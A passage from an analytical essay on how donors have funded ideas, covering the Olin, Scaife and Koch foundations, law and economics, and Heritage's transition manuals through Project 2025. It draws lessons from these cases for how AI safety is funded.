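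He also decided that the foundation should close within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*, a friendly account from an association of donors, gives several reasons. Henry Ford II had resigned from the Ford Foundation in 1976, and Olin didn't want later trustees spending his fortune on causes he disliked. He also feared tighter regulation of foundations and thought concentrated spending would achieve more.

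A foundation meant to last forever usually spends about 5% of its assets a year. The Olin Foundation never had more than $150 million, yet in the late 1980s and early 1990s it spent $20 million a year, about three times the usual rate. It could keep this up because its investments were earning 12 to 18% a year in a booming stock market. By its closure in 2005 it had given away $343 million according to Militarist Monitor's *John M. Olin Foundation*, or about $370 million according to other accounts. The biggest recipients were universities. Powerbase's *John M Olin Foundation* lists $26 million for Harvard between 1985 and 2005, $21 million each for Chicago and Washington University in St. Louis, and $17 million for Yale. The Heritage Foundation received the most of any think tank, at under $9 million. Not all the university money was political, though. Washington University, for example,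 named its business school after Olin.

Scaife, an heir to the Mellon banking fortune, preferred think tanks and supported the same ones year after year. In 1999 *The Washington Post* counted at least $340 million that he had given to conservative causes over four decades. He was funding Heritage by the mid-1970s and was still one of its trustees when he died in 2014. Much of his money was general support, which a think tank can spend on salaries, rent or whatever subject Congress takes up next, while a project grant pays for one named piece of work and ends with it.

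Koch's total is harder to estimate, because much of the money came from other wealthy donors who attended his seminars. In 2015 his network told them it planned to spend $889 million over the 2016 election cycle, on politics as well as ideas. His family's foundations gave policy institutes much less. *War of Ideas* (Rich 2005) records less than $2 million in grants from three of the foundations in 2002.

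Koch's network did have a written theory of how to give. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), a version of a 1996 article, sets it out. Richard Fink, Koch's chief adviser for many years, adapted the theory from Hayek's work on production. In the textbook example, a castaway who catches fish by hand stays poor until he has saved enough food to spend a few days making a net. A developed economy is a long chain of such investments, running from raw materials through intermediate goods to consumer goods. Fink thought policy worked the same way. Universities supply the raw material, abstract theory that most people can't use. Think tanks turn it into proposals, and activist groups explain the proposals to citizens and build coalitions to press for them.

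Fink wanted donors to stop arguing about which kind of organization was best, because each has faults that the others make up for. He thought academics mostly write for one another. Think tanks produce more papers than anyone can read, measure their success by press coverage and often have no realistic plan for carrying out a policy. Activists lose sight of the larger aim and compromise too easily. Koch and Fink built organizations for every stage, including the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia and the activist group that became Americans for Prosperity. According to KochDocs' *1996 “Structure of Social Change” by Koch Industries Executive VP Richard Fink* (2019), a page in an archive run by critics, Fink left out Koch's funding of the politicians whom the activists then pressed to adopt the policies.

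Hayek had expected ideas to spread almost automatically once intellectuals accepted them. Fink, who admired him, evidently thought they needed pushing.

### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to explain legal rules and to decide what they should be. Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor who later became a judge, argued that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a shopkeeper could mend a loose stair for $100, and the stair has a 1% chance of causing a fall that costs the victim $20,000. The expected loss is $200, so a shopkeeper who doesn't mend the stair is careless and has to pay if someone falls. The economist Gary Becker applied similar arithmetic to crime. If the police catch one thief in four, the penalty for stealing $500 has to be worth more than $2,000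 to deter someone who thinks only about money.

The standard history of how this approach spread is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) summarizes the book for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The approach began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, was there because Hayek had persuaded a private foundation to fund him. Early scholars found the work easy. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school, remembered Posner spending six weeks on family law and then publishing articles saying that everything in the field was wrong, to which the specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong.

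Henry Manne, a law professor, did the most to spread law and economics beyond Chicago. He raised money to teach economics to law professors and opened a Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami in 1974, which he later moved to Emory and then to George Mason. He also arranged fellowships for economists to study for law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts.

The Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and became its largest funder for more than twenty years. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools didn't want to be left out, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and allied foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for a permanent place in leading law schools. Philanthropy Roundtable's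 *Linking Law and Economics* reports that the Supreme Court's clerks included someone from an Olin programme in nearly every year from 1985.

It probably helped that the subject wasn't reliably conservative. Teles's reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, notes that some professors in the field were not conservatives. The subject gave young academics of any politics a simple model for writing the articles they needed to get tenure, so a donor who insisted on political loyalty would have reached fewer of them.

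### What happened to judges who took the course

Manne's best-known project was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. The Center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges to bring their families. Friedman taught in the course and liked to open with the case for legalizing drugs. Paul Samuelson, a leading Keynesian, also taught, usually about personal investing. George Priest, a regular instructor, thought the inclusion of liberals was mostly for show, since Manne kept them on safe topics. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous", he wrote. Businesses paid much of the cost. Manne once wrote to eleven large companies, stressing antitrust law, and each sent $10,000.

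Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. They matched the attendance lists to about 200,000 appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and to about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. Judges who choose to study economics may differ from judges who don't, so the main comparison leaves out those who never went. It sets judges who have just attended against colleagues on the same court, in the same year, who went earlier or would go later. For each decision the model is:

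decision = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × (1 if the judge has attended, otherwise 0) + error

The judge effect removes each judge's usual leanings, and the court-and-year effect removes whatever influenced the whole court at once. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course were not getting different kinds of cases. γ is the remaining change after the course. The method depends on the year of attendance being close to accidental. This is plausible from 1977 until the late 1980s, because the course was oversubscribed, took applicants in order and moved late ones to the next session.

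| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 16 percentage points | Votes were already moving this way in the three years before |
| Prison sentence after a conviction | Up about 6 percentage points | Data start in 1992, when economic ideas were already familiar |
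| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up about 30 percentage points within six years | Rests on a hand-coded sample of 5% of cases |
| Votes in antitrust cases | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The second row is the most important for policy and also the most open to doubt. If the judges who signed up were already becoming less favorable to regulators, the estimate credits the course with a change that had begun before it. Some reasonable adjustments remove this earlier trend and leave the effect, but Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule the problem out. The design also can't measure long-run effects, because the comparison group eventually takes the same course.

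They also estimate how much the course contributed to the conservative turn in the courts. They multiply their lowest figure for economic cases, a rise of 5 percentage points, by the 40% of judges who attended and get 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. Their claims have become more modest over time. In an early draft, *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that the training predicted some rulings better than a judge's political party did, but the abstract of the later version omits the comparison.

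Even with these problems, this is some of the best evidence that paying to spread an idea can change what officials do. The funding also worked without a crisis. Joseph and Howe knew the IEA's arguments when they served in Heath's cabinet, but they went along with the opposite policy because ministers need the support of colleagues, their party and voters. Federal judges have life tenure and regularly rule on cases involving regulators, so a judge who changed his mind could act on it within weeks.

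The sentencing result should make donors more careful. Manne's curriculum included little criminal law, and there is no sign that anyone intended it to send more people to prison. Judges seem to have learned a general way of thinking about deterrence and applied it to sentencing on their own. The effect was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant, possibly because of Friedman's influence.

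### The law firms that failed

Other conservative money in the law achieved much less at first. In the 1970s businessmen funded regional legal foundations, such as the Pacific Legal Foundation in California and the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver, to copy the liberal public-interest firms that had been winning cases for a decade. The foundations were not short of money, according to FindLaw's review of Teles, but they mostly filed amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by outsiders in other people's cases. Their donors were also less keen on free markets when a state government offered to help their own companies, and the foundations could hardly sue over favours to their own donors.

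In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who soon joined the Reagan administration, wrote a scathing report on these firms for the Scaife Foundation. He argued that they seemed to serve business and would never attract idealistic young lawyers. He wanted firms to specialize by issue, work from Washington, keep their distance from companies and take the side of the underdog. He also wanted donors to compete for law students and to stop paying for activities that were easy to count but achieved little.

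Many conservative donors took the advice, and by the 1990s they were funding newer firms. The Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991) ran their own cases and kept their distance from business. The Institute for Justice also sought sympathetic clients, and made its name defending African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers against licensing rules. In 2005 it lost *Kelo v. City of New London*, a case about a city's power to take private homes for development, but it won public support. None of the older firms had a comparable record at the Supreme Court.

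Donors also backed the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had started in the early 1980s because they felt isolated among liberal professors. It holds debates but takes no position on issues and doesn't endorse judges, so it avoids the quarrels that taking sides would cause. Members practiced arguing and got to know each other. The Reagan administration, which wanted committed conservatives in its legal jobs, treated membership as a good sign. Teles thinks the contacts were so valuable because people came for the debates rather than to network. He warns imitators against building a network without an activity that clever people would attend for its own sake.

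He credits the donors with patience toward people and long-term aims. They accepted goals that nobody could measure, such as changing what law students considered respectable, and relied on their own judgement of the people running a project instead of numerical targets. They also funded a range of projects. When one failed, they said so and moved the money, usually to new organizations because the old ones rarely changed. They did not, for example, give the regional law firms another twenty years to prove themselves.

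A review that the Federalist Society itself published criticises Teles for being determined to tell a success story when the battle over the law was still one-sided in the liberals' favour. The failures may also have been less complete than he suggests, because a firm can lose in court and still train people for government. HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018) describes veterans of conservative legal groups arguing with traditional Republican lawyers inside the Reagan administration and gradually shaping a radical agenda on property rights. James Watt went from running Mountain States to being Reagan's interior secretary.

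### The liberal foundations that spent more

People study Olin because his side won. Testing whether his methods caused the victory would require comparing him with donors who spent as much and lost, and Andrew Rich's comparison comes closest to that. In 2002, twelve leading conservative foundations gave policy institutes $29 million. Twelve progressive foundations gave $38 million, and the country's fifteen largest foundations, few of them conservative, gave $136 million.

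Rich concludes that conservatives won because they spent their money better. The Bradley and Mott foundations gave policy institutes similar amounts in 2000, about $6.5 million and $7.5 million. But Bradley gave $3.8 million of that as general support, while Mott gave only $460,000. Liberal foundations also tended to organize by issue, so the groups they funded did the same. Conservative think tanks covered all issues and could switch from environmental rules to pensions when Congress did. Many liberal donors wanted neutral research and were uneasy about anything that looked political. James Piereson, who ran Olin's foundation, told Rich that liberals "support projects but not institutions."

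The numbers show only that total spending in 2002 doesn't account for who was winning, so they don't confirm this explanation. They fit just as well with the view that neither side's think tanks mattered much, and that conservatives won because of stagflation or because voters' views had shifted. Figures for one late year also leave out earlier changes in spending. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation and others cut back their Washington grants after the stock market fell and the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s disappointed them, so conservatives may have faced less competition in the decade that mattered most.

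Muehlhauser raises a different objection. Market liberalism reliably benefits large companies and their owners, who could be expected to fund it, and the same approach may work less well for ideas that don't have rich supporters. But Teles's account begins with a liberal success. From the 1950s the Ford Foundation paid for legal aid, law school fellowships and later public-interest firms, and liberals dominated the legal profession for a generation. Long-term funding for lawyers seems to have worked for both liberals and conservatives, which is better evidence for the approach than either side's success alone.

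### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. Muehlhauser wrote his histories partly to guide that work, and chose cases that resembled the tiny field of AI risk in 2016. He found that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. He also warned against the example of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates sought public attention before doing much science and insulted scientists in related disciplines, which probably held both fields back. Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* draws similar lessons for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Vaughan recommends winning academic influence and developing talent, but cautions that nearly all successful movements rewrite their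 own history.

The early grants followed this advice. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. MATS is the closest thing AI safety has to Manne's fellowships, and it grew faster than they did.

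Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, and public grant lists suggest that its total AI safety giving was about $400 million, perhaps 70% of what all donors gave. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides roughly four fifths of Coefficient Giving's money across all causes. The conservatives had half a dozen substantial foundations that could disagree with one another. If Good Ventures lost interest in AI safety or misjudged what the field needed, few other donors could make up for it.

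That may change soon, because of money from the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Employees have pledged shares too, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company will match them. Olin's foundation gave away about a third of 1% of the founders' pledge in its lifetime, without adjusting for inflation.

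Only some of this money will reach AI safety, since charities for global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are hoping for it too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that people disagree about whether a flood of Anthropic money would be good for the charities closest to effective altruism. Horowitz's report gives one reason to doubt that it would be. A group that takes money from people whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares, and then advises governments on how to regulate Anthropic, is in much the same position as Mountain States was with its business patrons. Even if the donors are sincere and never ask for anything, the group's opponents will point to the money, and its staff will know that next year's salaries depend on it.

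Muehlhauser's worry that AI safety lacks a rich constituency therefore no longer holds as he stated it. AI safety now has rich supporters, but many of them own part of the industry, and other parts of the industry are spending against it. Leading the Future, a super-PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (A super-PAC can spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) It opposes state regulation of AI and targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. Groups that favour regulation have formed their own super-PACs, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is part of that effort.

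Olin and Scaife did not face a well-funded industry opposed to their aims. Their foundations could not have paid for a fight like this one anyway, because American law bars foundations from partisan campaigning. An AI safety foundation has the same limit. It can fund the drafting of a bill, but it can't campaign for the bill's sponsor when others pay to defeat them.

### Giving with only a few years in mind

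Conservative donors began by training students, who needed about twenty years to become judges. Many AI safety donors expect the most important decisions within a few years, so that part of the strategy is the least useful to them.

Spending down suits a donor with a short horizon better than it suited Olin. A $100 million fund earning 5% a year can spend $5 million a year forever, about $7 million a year to run out in 25 years, or about $23 million a year to run out in five. Holding money back for 2050 makes little sense for a donor who thinks the course of AI will be settled by 2032. The drawback is that grantees lose their funder all at once. Fortune (2008) reported the economist Robert Litan's view that law and economics had lost both momentum and funding after Olin's foundation closed. By then universities were paying for professorships in the subject, whereas a young AI policy group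 with one donor and no endowment would shut down.

Donors who want to spend quickly also need people to fund. Coefficient Giving's letter says that its AI grants might not grow dramatically in 2026, because starting new organizations takes much more staff time per dollar than enlarging old ones, though it brings greater benefits later. Teles found that change came mainly from new organizations, so donors in a hurry face an uncomfortable trade-off between spending quickly and starting new organizations. The letter also describes a new team that is preparing for the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon.

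General support becomes more valuable when time is short. A group with general support can drop a report on chip exports if a different question reaches Congress that month, while a group with a grant for that report has to finish it. General grants are also quick to write if the donor trusts the people receiving them, and they don't commit anyone to a plan that may be out of date in a year.

Teaching people who already hold power is the most promising thing to copy from Manne. The judges' rulings changed within a year or two of the course, so there was no need to wait for a new generation of judges. But by 1976 economics was an established discipline that judges of both parties trusted, and Nobel laureates were willing to teach it. AI safety has less settled knowledge to teach. A course that presented contested forecasts as fact would quickly lose its audience's trust. The sentencing result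 also suggests that even good teaching can lead to decisions nobody intended.

Bioethics, as Muehlhauser recounts it, may be a better model for AI safety funders than anything on the right, because it gained influence quickly. In the 1960s new treatments and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to deal with. Foundation money helped open two research centres, the Hastings Center in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars. When the government needed principles for research on human beings, one of the institute's early recruits was the main author of the Belmont Report, which still shapes the rules. The report came out in 1978, about seven years after the institute opened. But the bioethicists were lucky that doctors had left the subject to them, and AI companies have shown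 no sign of doing the same.

Donors who expect a short window also have to give before it opens. In early 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted that Congress would be readiest to pass an AI law just after its new members take their seats in January 2027, and that the chance would fade once the presidential primary campaigns start late that year. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Leicht is right, their first large gifts will arrive after the bargaining has begun, and the groups taking part will be those that existing donors have funded.

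## The Heritage Foundation's manuals for new presidents, from 1981 to Project 2025

One of the largest policy windows in American politics opens on a fixed date, 20 January every fourth year, when a presidential term begins. A new president has several thousand jobs to fill, and think tanks can prepare in advance. The Heritage Foundation has done so since 1979, writing a series of manuals called *Mandate for Leadership* that set out what an incoming conservative administration should change in each department. The 2023 edition, the book behind Project 2025, became the most famous because Democrats campaigned against it. Donald Trump said during the campaign that he had no idea who was behind Project 2025. Since winning the election, he has carried out a good deal of what the book proposed.

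### The first manual

Heritage's founders, Edwin Feulner and Paul Weyrich, were congressional aides who cared a lot about timing. In an interview for *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation* (White, 1981), Feulner complained that a think tank's study of the supersonic airliner would arrive the day after Congress had voted on it. He and Weyrich started Heritage in 1973, and it sent short papers to members of Congress before votes. In June 1981 its analysis of a plan to merge federal grants reached Congress a week before the committees met, and its analysis of their decisions arrived a day after they finished.

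The manual applied the same idea to the executive branch. In *Onward!*, the afterword to the 2023 edition, Feulner traces the manual to a trustees' meeting in autumn 1979. William Simon, the former Treasury secretary who ran Olin's foundation, and another former official recalled joining a new conservative administration and getting only vague encouragement to promote free markets. Career civil servants and holdovers from the previous administration briefed them, and had little wish to change anything.

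Heritage hired Charles Heatherly to edit the manual. He spent a year supervising about 250 contributors, and the project cost $100,000. Many contributors worked for Republicans in Congress. Ronald Docksai, an aide to Senator Orrin Hatch, planned the education section in the summer of 1980 with ten colleagues, most of them also on congressional staffs. According to the *Mandate for Leadership* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Heritage approached both presidential campaigns and only Reagan's replied. Reagan's aide Edwin Meese came to a dinner for the team leaders in July 1980 and endorsed the project.

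After the election, Heritage gave Reagan's transition team a draft of about 3,000 pages in 20 volumes, with more than 2,000 recommendations. A 1,093-page paperback followed in January 1981 and made *The Washington Post*'s bestseller list. Reagan handed out copies at his first cabinet meeting.

The manual went through the government department by department, so a new appointee could turn to the relevant chapter and start work. Much of it was specific. For the Department of Education, it recommended dropping a pending rule on bilingual teaching, replacing a 1965 schools law with block grants (lump sums for states to spend with few conditions), and interviewing within 30 days every official who approved grants. It also proposed abolishing the department.

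Heritage also supplied people for the Reagan administration. It gave Reagan the résumés of possible appointees, some of whom had helped write the manual. Fourteen of its staff served on his transition teams, and one of its vice presidents worked temporarily in the White House personnel office. *Heritage Provides Conservative Blueprint for Education Policy* (White, 1981) reported that two people who wrote the education chapter took senior jobs in the Education Department. Heatherly became the education secretary's executive secretary. James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary, had also contributed to the manual.

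### What the 60% figure measures

Heritage measures its influence by the share of its recommendations that a president adopts, but its figures for Reagan differ. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, writes in *A Promise to America*, the foreword to the 2023 edition, that more than 60% of the first manual had become policy by the end of 1981. In the same book, Feulner puts the figure for Reagan's first year at "almost half." Heritage's *Reagan and Heritage* (2004) claims nearly two-thirds, but for recommendations "adopted or attempted" over Reagan's whole presidency. The conservative commentator William F. Buckley, joking that Reagan's presidency was 60% successful for this reason, also gave 60% as the share of suggestions that Reagan acted upon.

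In late 1981, Heritage issued a report card that gave the education department 58%, for action on 17 of 29 recommendations. Onalee McGraw, the Heritage analyst who did the scoring, had helped write the education chapter. Education Week's *Excerpts from the Heritage ‘Report Card’* (1981) prints her verdicts, and only six of them record something as accomplished without a qualification such as "in part" or "spirit of". Her verdict on abolishing the department was "Proposed", and Reagan never abolished it.

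Two of McGraw's verdicts are particularly odd. Heritage wanted to keep funding the Teacher Corps and cut support for teacher centers. Congress folded both programs into block grants, and McGraw recorded the first recommendation as accomplished and the second as not done.

White (1981) reports in *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* that the other departments did worse than education. So Heritage's own count at the time fits Feulner's "almost half" much better than Roberts's figure, which probably comes from the looser count of everything Reagan attempted.

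Even a careful count would include things Reagan would have done anyway. The 2004 article gives the 1981 tax cut as its first example of Heritage's influence, but Reagan had campaigned on a large tax cut, and Republicans in Congress had been proposing one since the 1970s. The education authors recommended any of several versions of a block-grant bill that Representative John Ashbrook had introduced in 1980. Docksai described his task as helping a conservative administration carry out what the Republican convention had already decided.

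The manual saved the administration time in its first year. Terrel Bell, the education secretary, withdrew the bilingual rule less than three weeks after taking office. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, said the book let the administration "hit the ground running." One of the education authors told White that material they had given Meese was appearing "line for line" in the administration's proposals. Copied text is better evidence of the manual's influence than any percentage, because shared opinions are unlikely to produce the same wording. But several authors were by then working in the government and could have written similar text there, so the manual's largest effect may have been to help them get those jobs.

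Adopting a recommendation can also produce the opposite of what its authors wanted. They had asked for a panel of distinguished citizens to review school curricula, and McGraw credited Bell with appointing a national commission on education. In 1983 the commission published *A Nation at Risk*, an alarming report on American schools. The report made education a national issue and helped end talk of abolishing the department.

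Heritage blamed most of the other departments' shortfalls on the White House making appointments too slowly or choosing people who did not share Reagan's goals. Feulner came to sum this up as "people are policy."

Heritage produced a second manual for Reagan's second term and claims that he used 22 of its proposals in one speech in 1985. Later editions got less attention until 2016. A year after Trump took office, Heritage counted 334 recommendations in the 2016 edition and reported that he had embraced 64% of them. The 64% included items in Trump's budget, which is only a request to Congress, and items still "under consideration." Trump liked the comparison with Reagan and often repeated it.

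### Preparing for a known date

The Institute of Economic Affairs had to keep its arguments current for about twenty years. A transition manual only has to be current on one known date, so the people preparing it can draft orders that would be outdated in two years, list people who are available that winter, and time recruits' training to finish as jobs open up. Hardly any of this would be worth paying for to prepare for a crisis of unknown date.

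A crisis can change the minds of a proposal's opponents, as stagflation did with some Keynesians, while an election replaces them. Feulner said that the first manual was by and for Republican policymakers, and it contained little to persuade anyone else. That is an efficient way to write proposals that need only a president's signature, but it works less well for those that need votes in Congress. A later president can also undo an order as easily as it was signed. In October 2020, two weeks before he lost the election, Trump signed an order making it easier to fire many civil servants, and Joe Biden revoked it within days of taking office.

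The other risk is that the wrong candidate wins. Feulner said in 1981 that Heritage would have had to absorb the cost if Reagan had lost. But the same authors could have revised the text for the next election four years later, whereas an organization waiting for a crisis doesn't know when it will get another chance.

### The four parts of Project 2025

Heritage launched Project 2025 in April 2022, almost three years before the inauguration it was preparing for. Its director, Paul Dans, who had worked in the government's personnel office under Trump, explains the timing in Heritage's *A Note on “Project 2025”* (2023). Candidates usually started planning a transition in the late spring of election year or after their party had nominated them, which he considered too late. He thought a president's power was greatest in the opening days.

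The book, which Heritage published in April 2023, is the first of what Dans calls four pillars. Its 30 chapters mostly cover individual departments and agencies. Roberts counts more than 400 contributors and Feulner more than 360. Where conservatives disagreed, the editors left the choice to the next president. The material on trade, for instance, includes one essay in favor of protecting American manufacturers and another in favor of rejoining a Pacific trade agreement.

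The next two parts were a personnel database and the Presidential Administration Academy. Anyone who wanted a job could create a profile in the database, and the project's partner organizations would review the profiles and recommend candidates to the president-elect's team. The academy offered newcomers online courses on how the government works, and more experienced people could attend seminars in person.

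The fourth part was the playbook, a set of transition plans for each agency covering the first 180 days. Heritage didn't publish it, so outsiders can't compare it with what happened. Russell Vought, who wrote the book's chapter on the president's own offices, was doing similar work at his own think tank. In 2024 he told undercover journalists that the think tank was drafting hundreds of orders, regulations and memos.

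Heritage had done much of this informally in 1980, when it passed résumés and lent staff to Reagan's team. Project 2025 did it on a far larger scale and brought in other organizations. More than 50 had joined by the time the book came out, and CIPS's *Neoliberal Thinkers in the Age of Trump* later counted over 100 on the advisory board. Sharing the work made it harder for a rival group to present a competing conservative plan. It also made the project answerable for whatever any of its hundreds of contributors wrote.

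### The cost of publishing early

In 1980 Heritage held its manual back until Reagan had won. The Project 2025 edition came out more than eighteen months before the election, partly because it was also meant to recruit staff. Dans called it "functionally an invitation" to come and work in Washington, and the project's database and academy needed publicity to reach applicants.

The contents had changed too. In *The Mandate for Leadership, Then and Now* (2024), the historian Phillips-Fein, who dislikes both books, finds the 1980 text mostly cool in tone, with little on abortion, religion or sexuality. It even conceded that the country had made remarkable progress in controlling pollution. The new book opens with Roberts's attack on a "totalitarian cult" of left-wing activists. A few pages later he proposes outlawing pornography and imprisoning the people who produce it. That proposal was easier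 to quote in an attack advertisement than a plan to reorganize the office of school improvement would have been.

Kamala Harris's campaign ran advertisements tying Trump to the project, and speakers at the Democratic convention used an oversized copy of the book as a prop. *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) points out that Democrats attacked proposals Trump supported, such as closing the Department of Education, and others he had not endorsed, such as a ban on mailing abortion pills. Polls showed the plan was deeply unpopular. In July 2024 Trump wrote that he had no idea who was behind it, though several of his closest advisers had contributed to it. Dans resigned at the end of the month.

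Tevi Troy, a historian of the presidency, thinks the disavowal made things worse. In NPR's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026), he said the campaign could have described the book as an ordinary think tank agenda to look at after the election. George W. Bush had used ideas from the Hoover Institution, and Barack Obama had used the Center for American Progress. Instead the project became "radioactive". He may be right, but those think tanks had not published a 900-page agenda under a name that included the year of the inauguration.

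Trump won anyway, so Heritage suffered most of the political damage. The head of his transition team said the team would have nothing to do with the project, so the database was probably not used much. Contributors still got senior jobs. Vought returned to run the Office of Management and Budget, which controls spending and reviews regulations, and Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. Tangle's *Following up on Project 2025* also lists Tom Homan, who runs border policy, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA.

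Their appointments are weak evidence that the project placed people in government. Vought had held the same post in Trump's first term, Carr was already a commissioner, and Homan and Ratcliffe had both worked for Trump before. Trump would probably have hired all four even if Heritage had never written a book. By October 2025 he was boasting of a meeting with Vought, "he of PROJECT 2025 Fame."

### How much the administration has carried out

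The most methodical count of Project 2025 recommendations acted on comes from critics. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker*, run with another left-leaning group, Governing for Impact, follows 532 recommended domestic policy actions at 20 agencies, all of which the executive branch can take by itself. By February 2026 the administration had "initiated or completed" 283 of them, or 53%. The share was 28% in April 2025 and 47% that October, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Tracking Project 2025 Update* (2025), so most of the activity came in the first nine months.

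Two Reddit users created the Project 2025 Tracker, which follows 321 objectives, some of which need action by Congress. Its entries run to August 2026 and mark 141 objectives (44%) as done and 70 as in progress, which together make 66%. The press has sometimes confused these two kinds of percentage. Baio, in *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda*, reported 115 completed objectives out of 317 as about 46%, when it is 36%. The 46% probably included partial credit for work in progress.

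The two lists come from the same book, but one has 532 items and the other 321, because their compilers had to decide what counts as a recommendation. The shorter list began when one of the two Reddit users, writing as KeepTrack (2025) in *Project 2025 tracker is now live*, pulled nearly 300 "measurable objectives" from the book. Turning a paragraph into five easy items instead of one hard one would change the score. Every item also counts equally, so dismantling the foreign aid agency adds no more to the score than restoring an office in the health department.

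The Project 2025 Tracker also marks some proposals as done that have not been fully carried out. It lists the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act, which made companies disclose their owners, as complete because the Treasury stopped collecting the data. Only Congress can repeal an act, and a later administration could start collecting the data again. The tracker also lists the weakening of federal employee unions as complete, although, according to the same entry, a court blocked the order.

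In June 2026 Heritage told donors that the administration had implemented 53% of Project 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) notes that the figure aligns with the Center for Progressive Reform's. This is less reassuring than agreement between opponents usually is, because both have a reason to want a high number. Heritage was raising money on its influence, and the Center was warning people about it. Heritage may also have simply borrowed the number, since the Center left out everything that needs Congress and a count of the whole book would be unlikely to give exactly 53% too.

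None of these counts has a baseline for what Trump would have done without the manual. To estimate its effect, someone would have to separate the recommendations that Trump had already promised, or that any recent Republican president would have carried out, from the ones that appeared only in the manual. Nobody seems to have done this systematically. Following individual recommendations is slower but shows more about the manual's influence.

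### From the page to the courts

Most career federal employees can appeal if they are fired, and the agency has to show a reason. The order that Trump signed in October 2020 created a new category, Schedule F, for employees who influence policy and removed most of these protections from them. The 2023 book recommends bringing Schedule F back.

Trump did so on his first day in office in 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. In June 2026 he signed a further order that moved almost 8,000 positions into the category (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had a week to carry it out (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The government had earlier estimated that the change might cover about 50,000 people.

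In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the administration in a related case. He found that firing career staff under the president's constitutional powers alone violates both the civil service law and the separation of powers, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*. The administration had argued that the law usurps the president's powers. The ruling did not cover the June order, which faces its own challenges.

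Heritage can't claim much credit for Schedule F. PolitiFact's *Empower the president to remove federal workers through Schedule F* reports that Trump promised during his campaign, shortly before the book came out, to "immediately re-issue" his 2020 order. James Sherk, who designed the policy in Trump's first term, spent the years between Trump's terms at a rival think tank and then returned to the White House. The book helped keep the idea in circulation, but Sherk and Trump were both still there to revive it.

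The second recommendation concerned agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members a president could fire only for specific failings. The Supreme Court had upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In the chapter on the Justice Department, Gene Hamilton, a former Trump official, recommended that the department formally take the position that the ruling violates the separation of powers.

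In February 2025 the department told Congress that it would no longer defend the protection. In March Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A lower court found the firing unlawful. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse that decision and overturn the 1935 precedent, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes.

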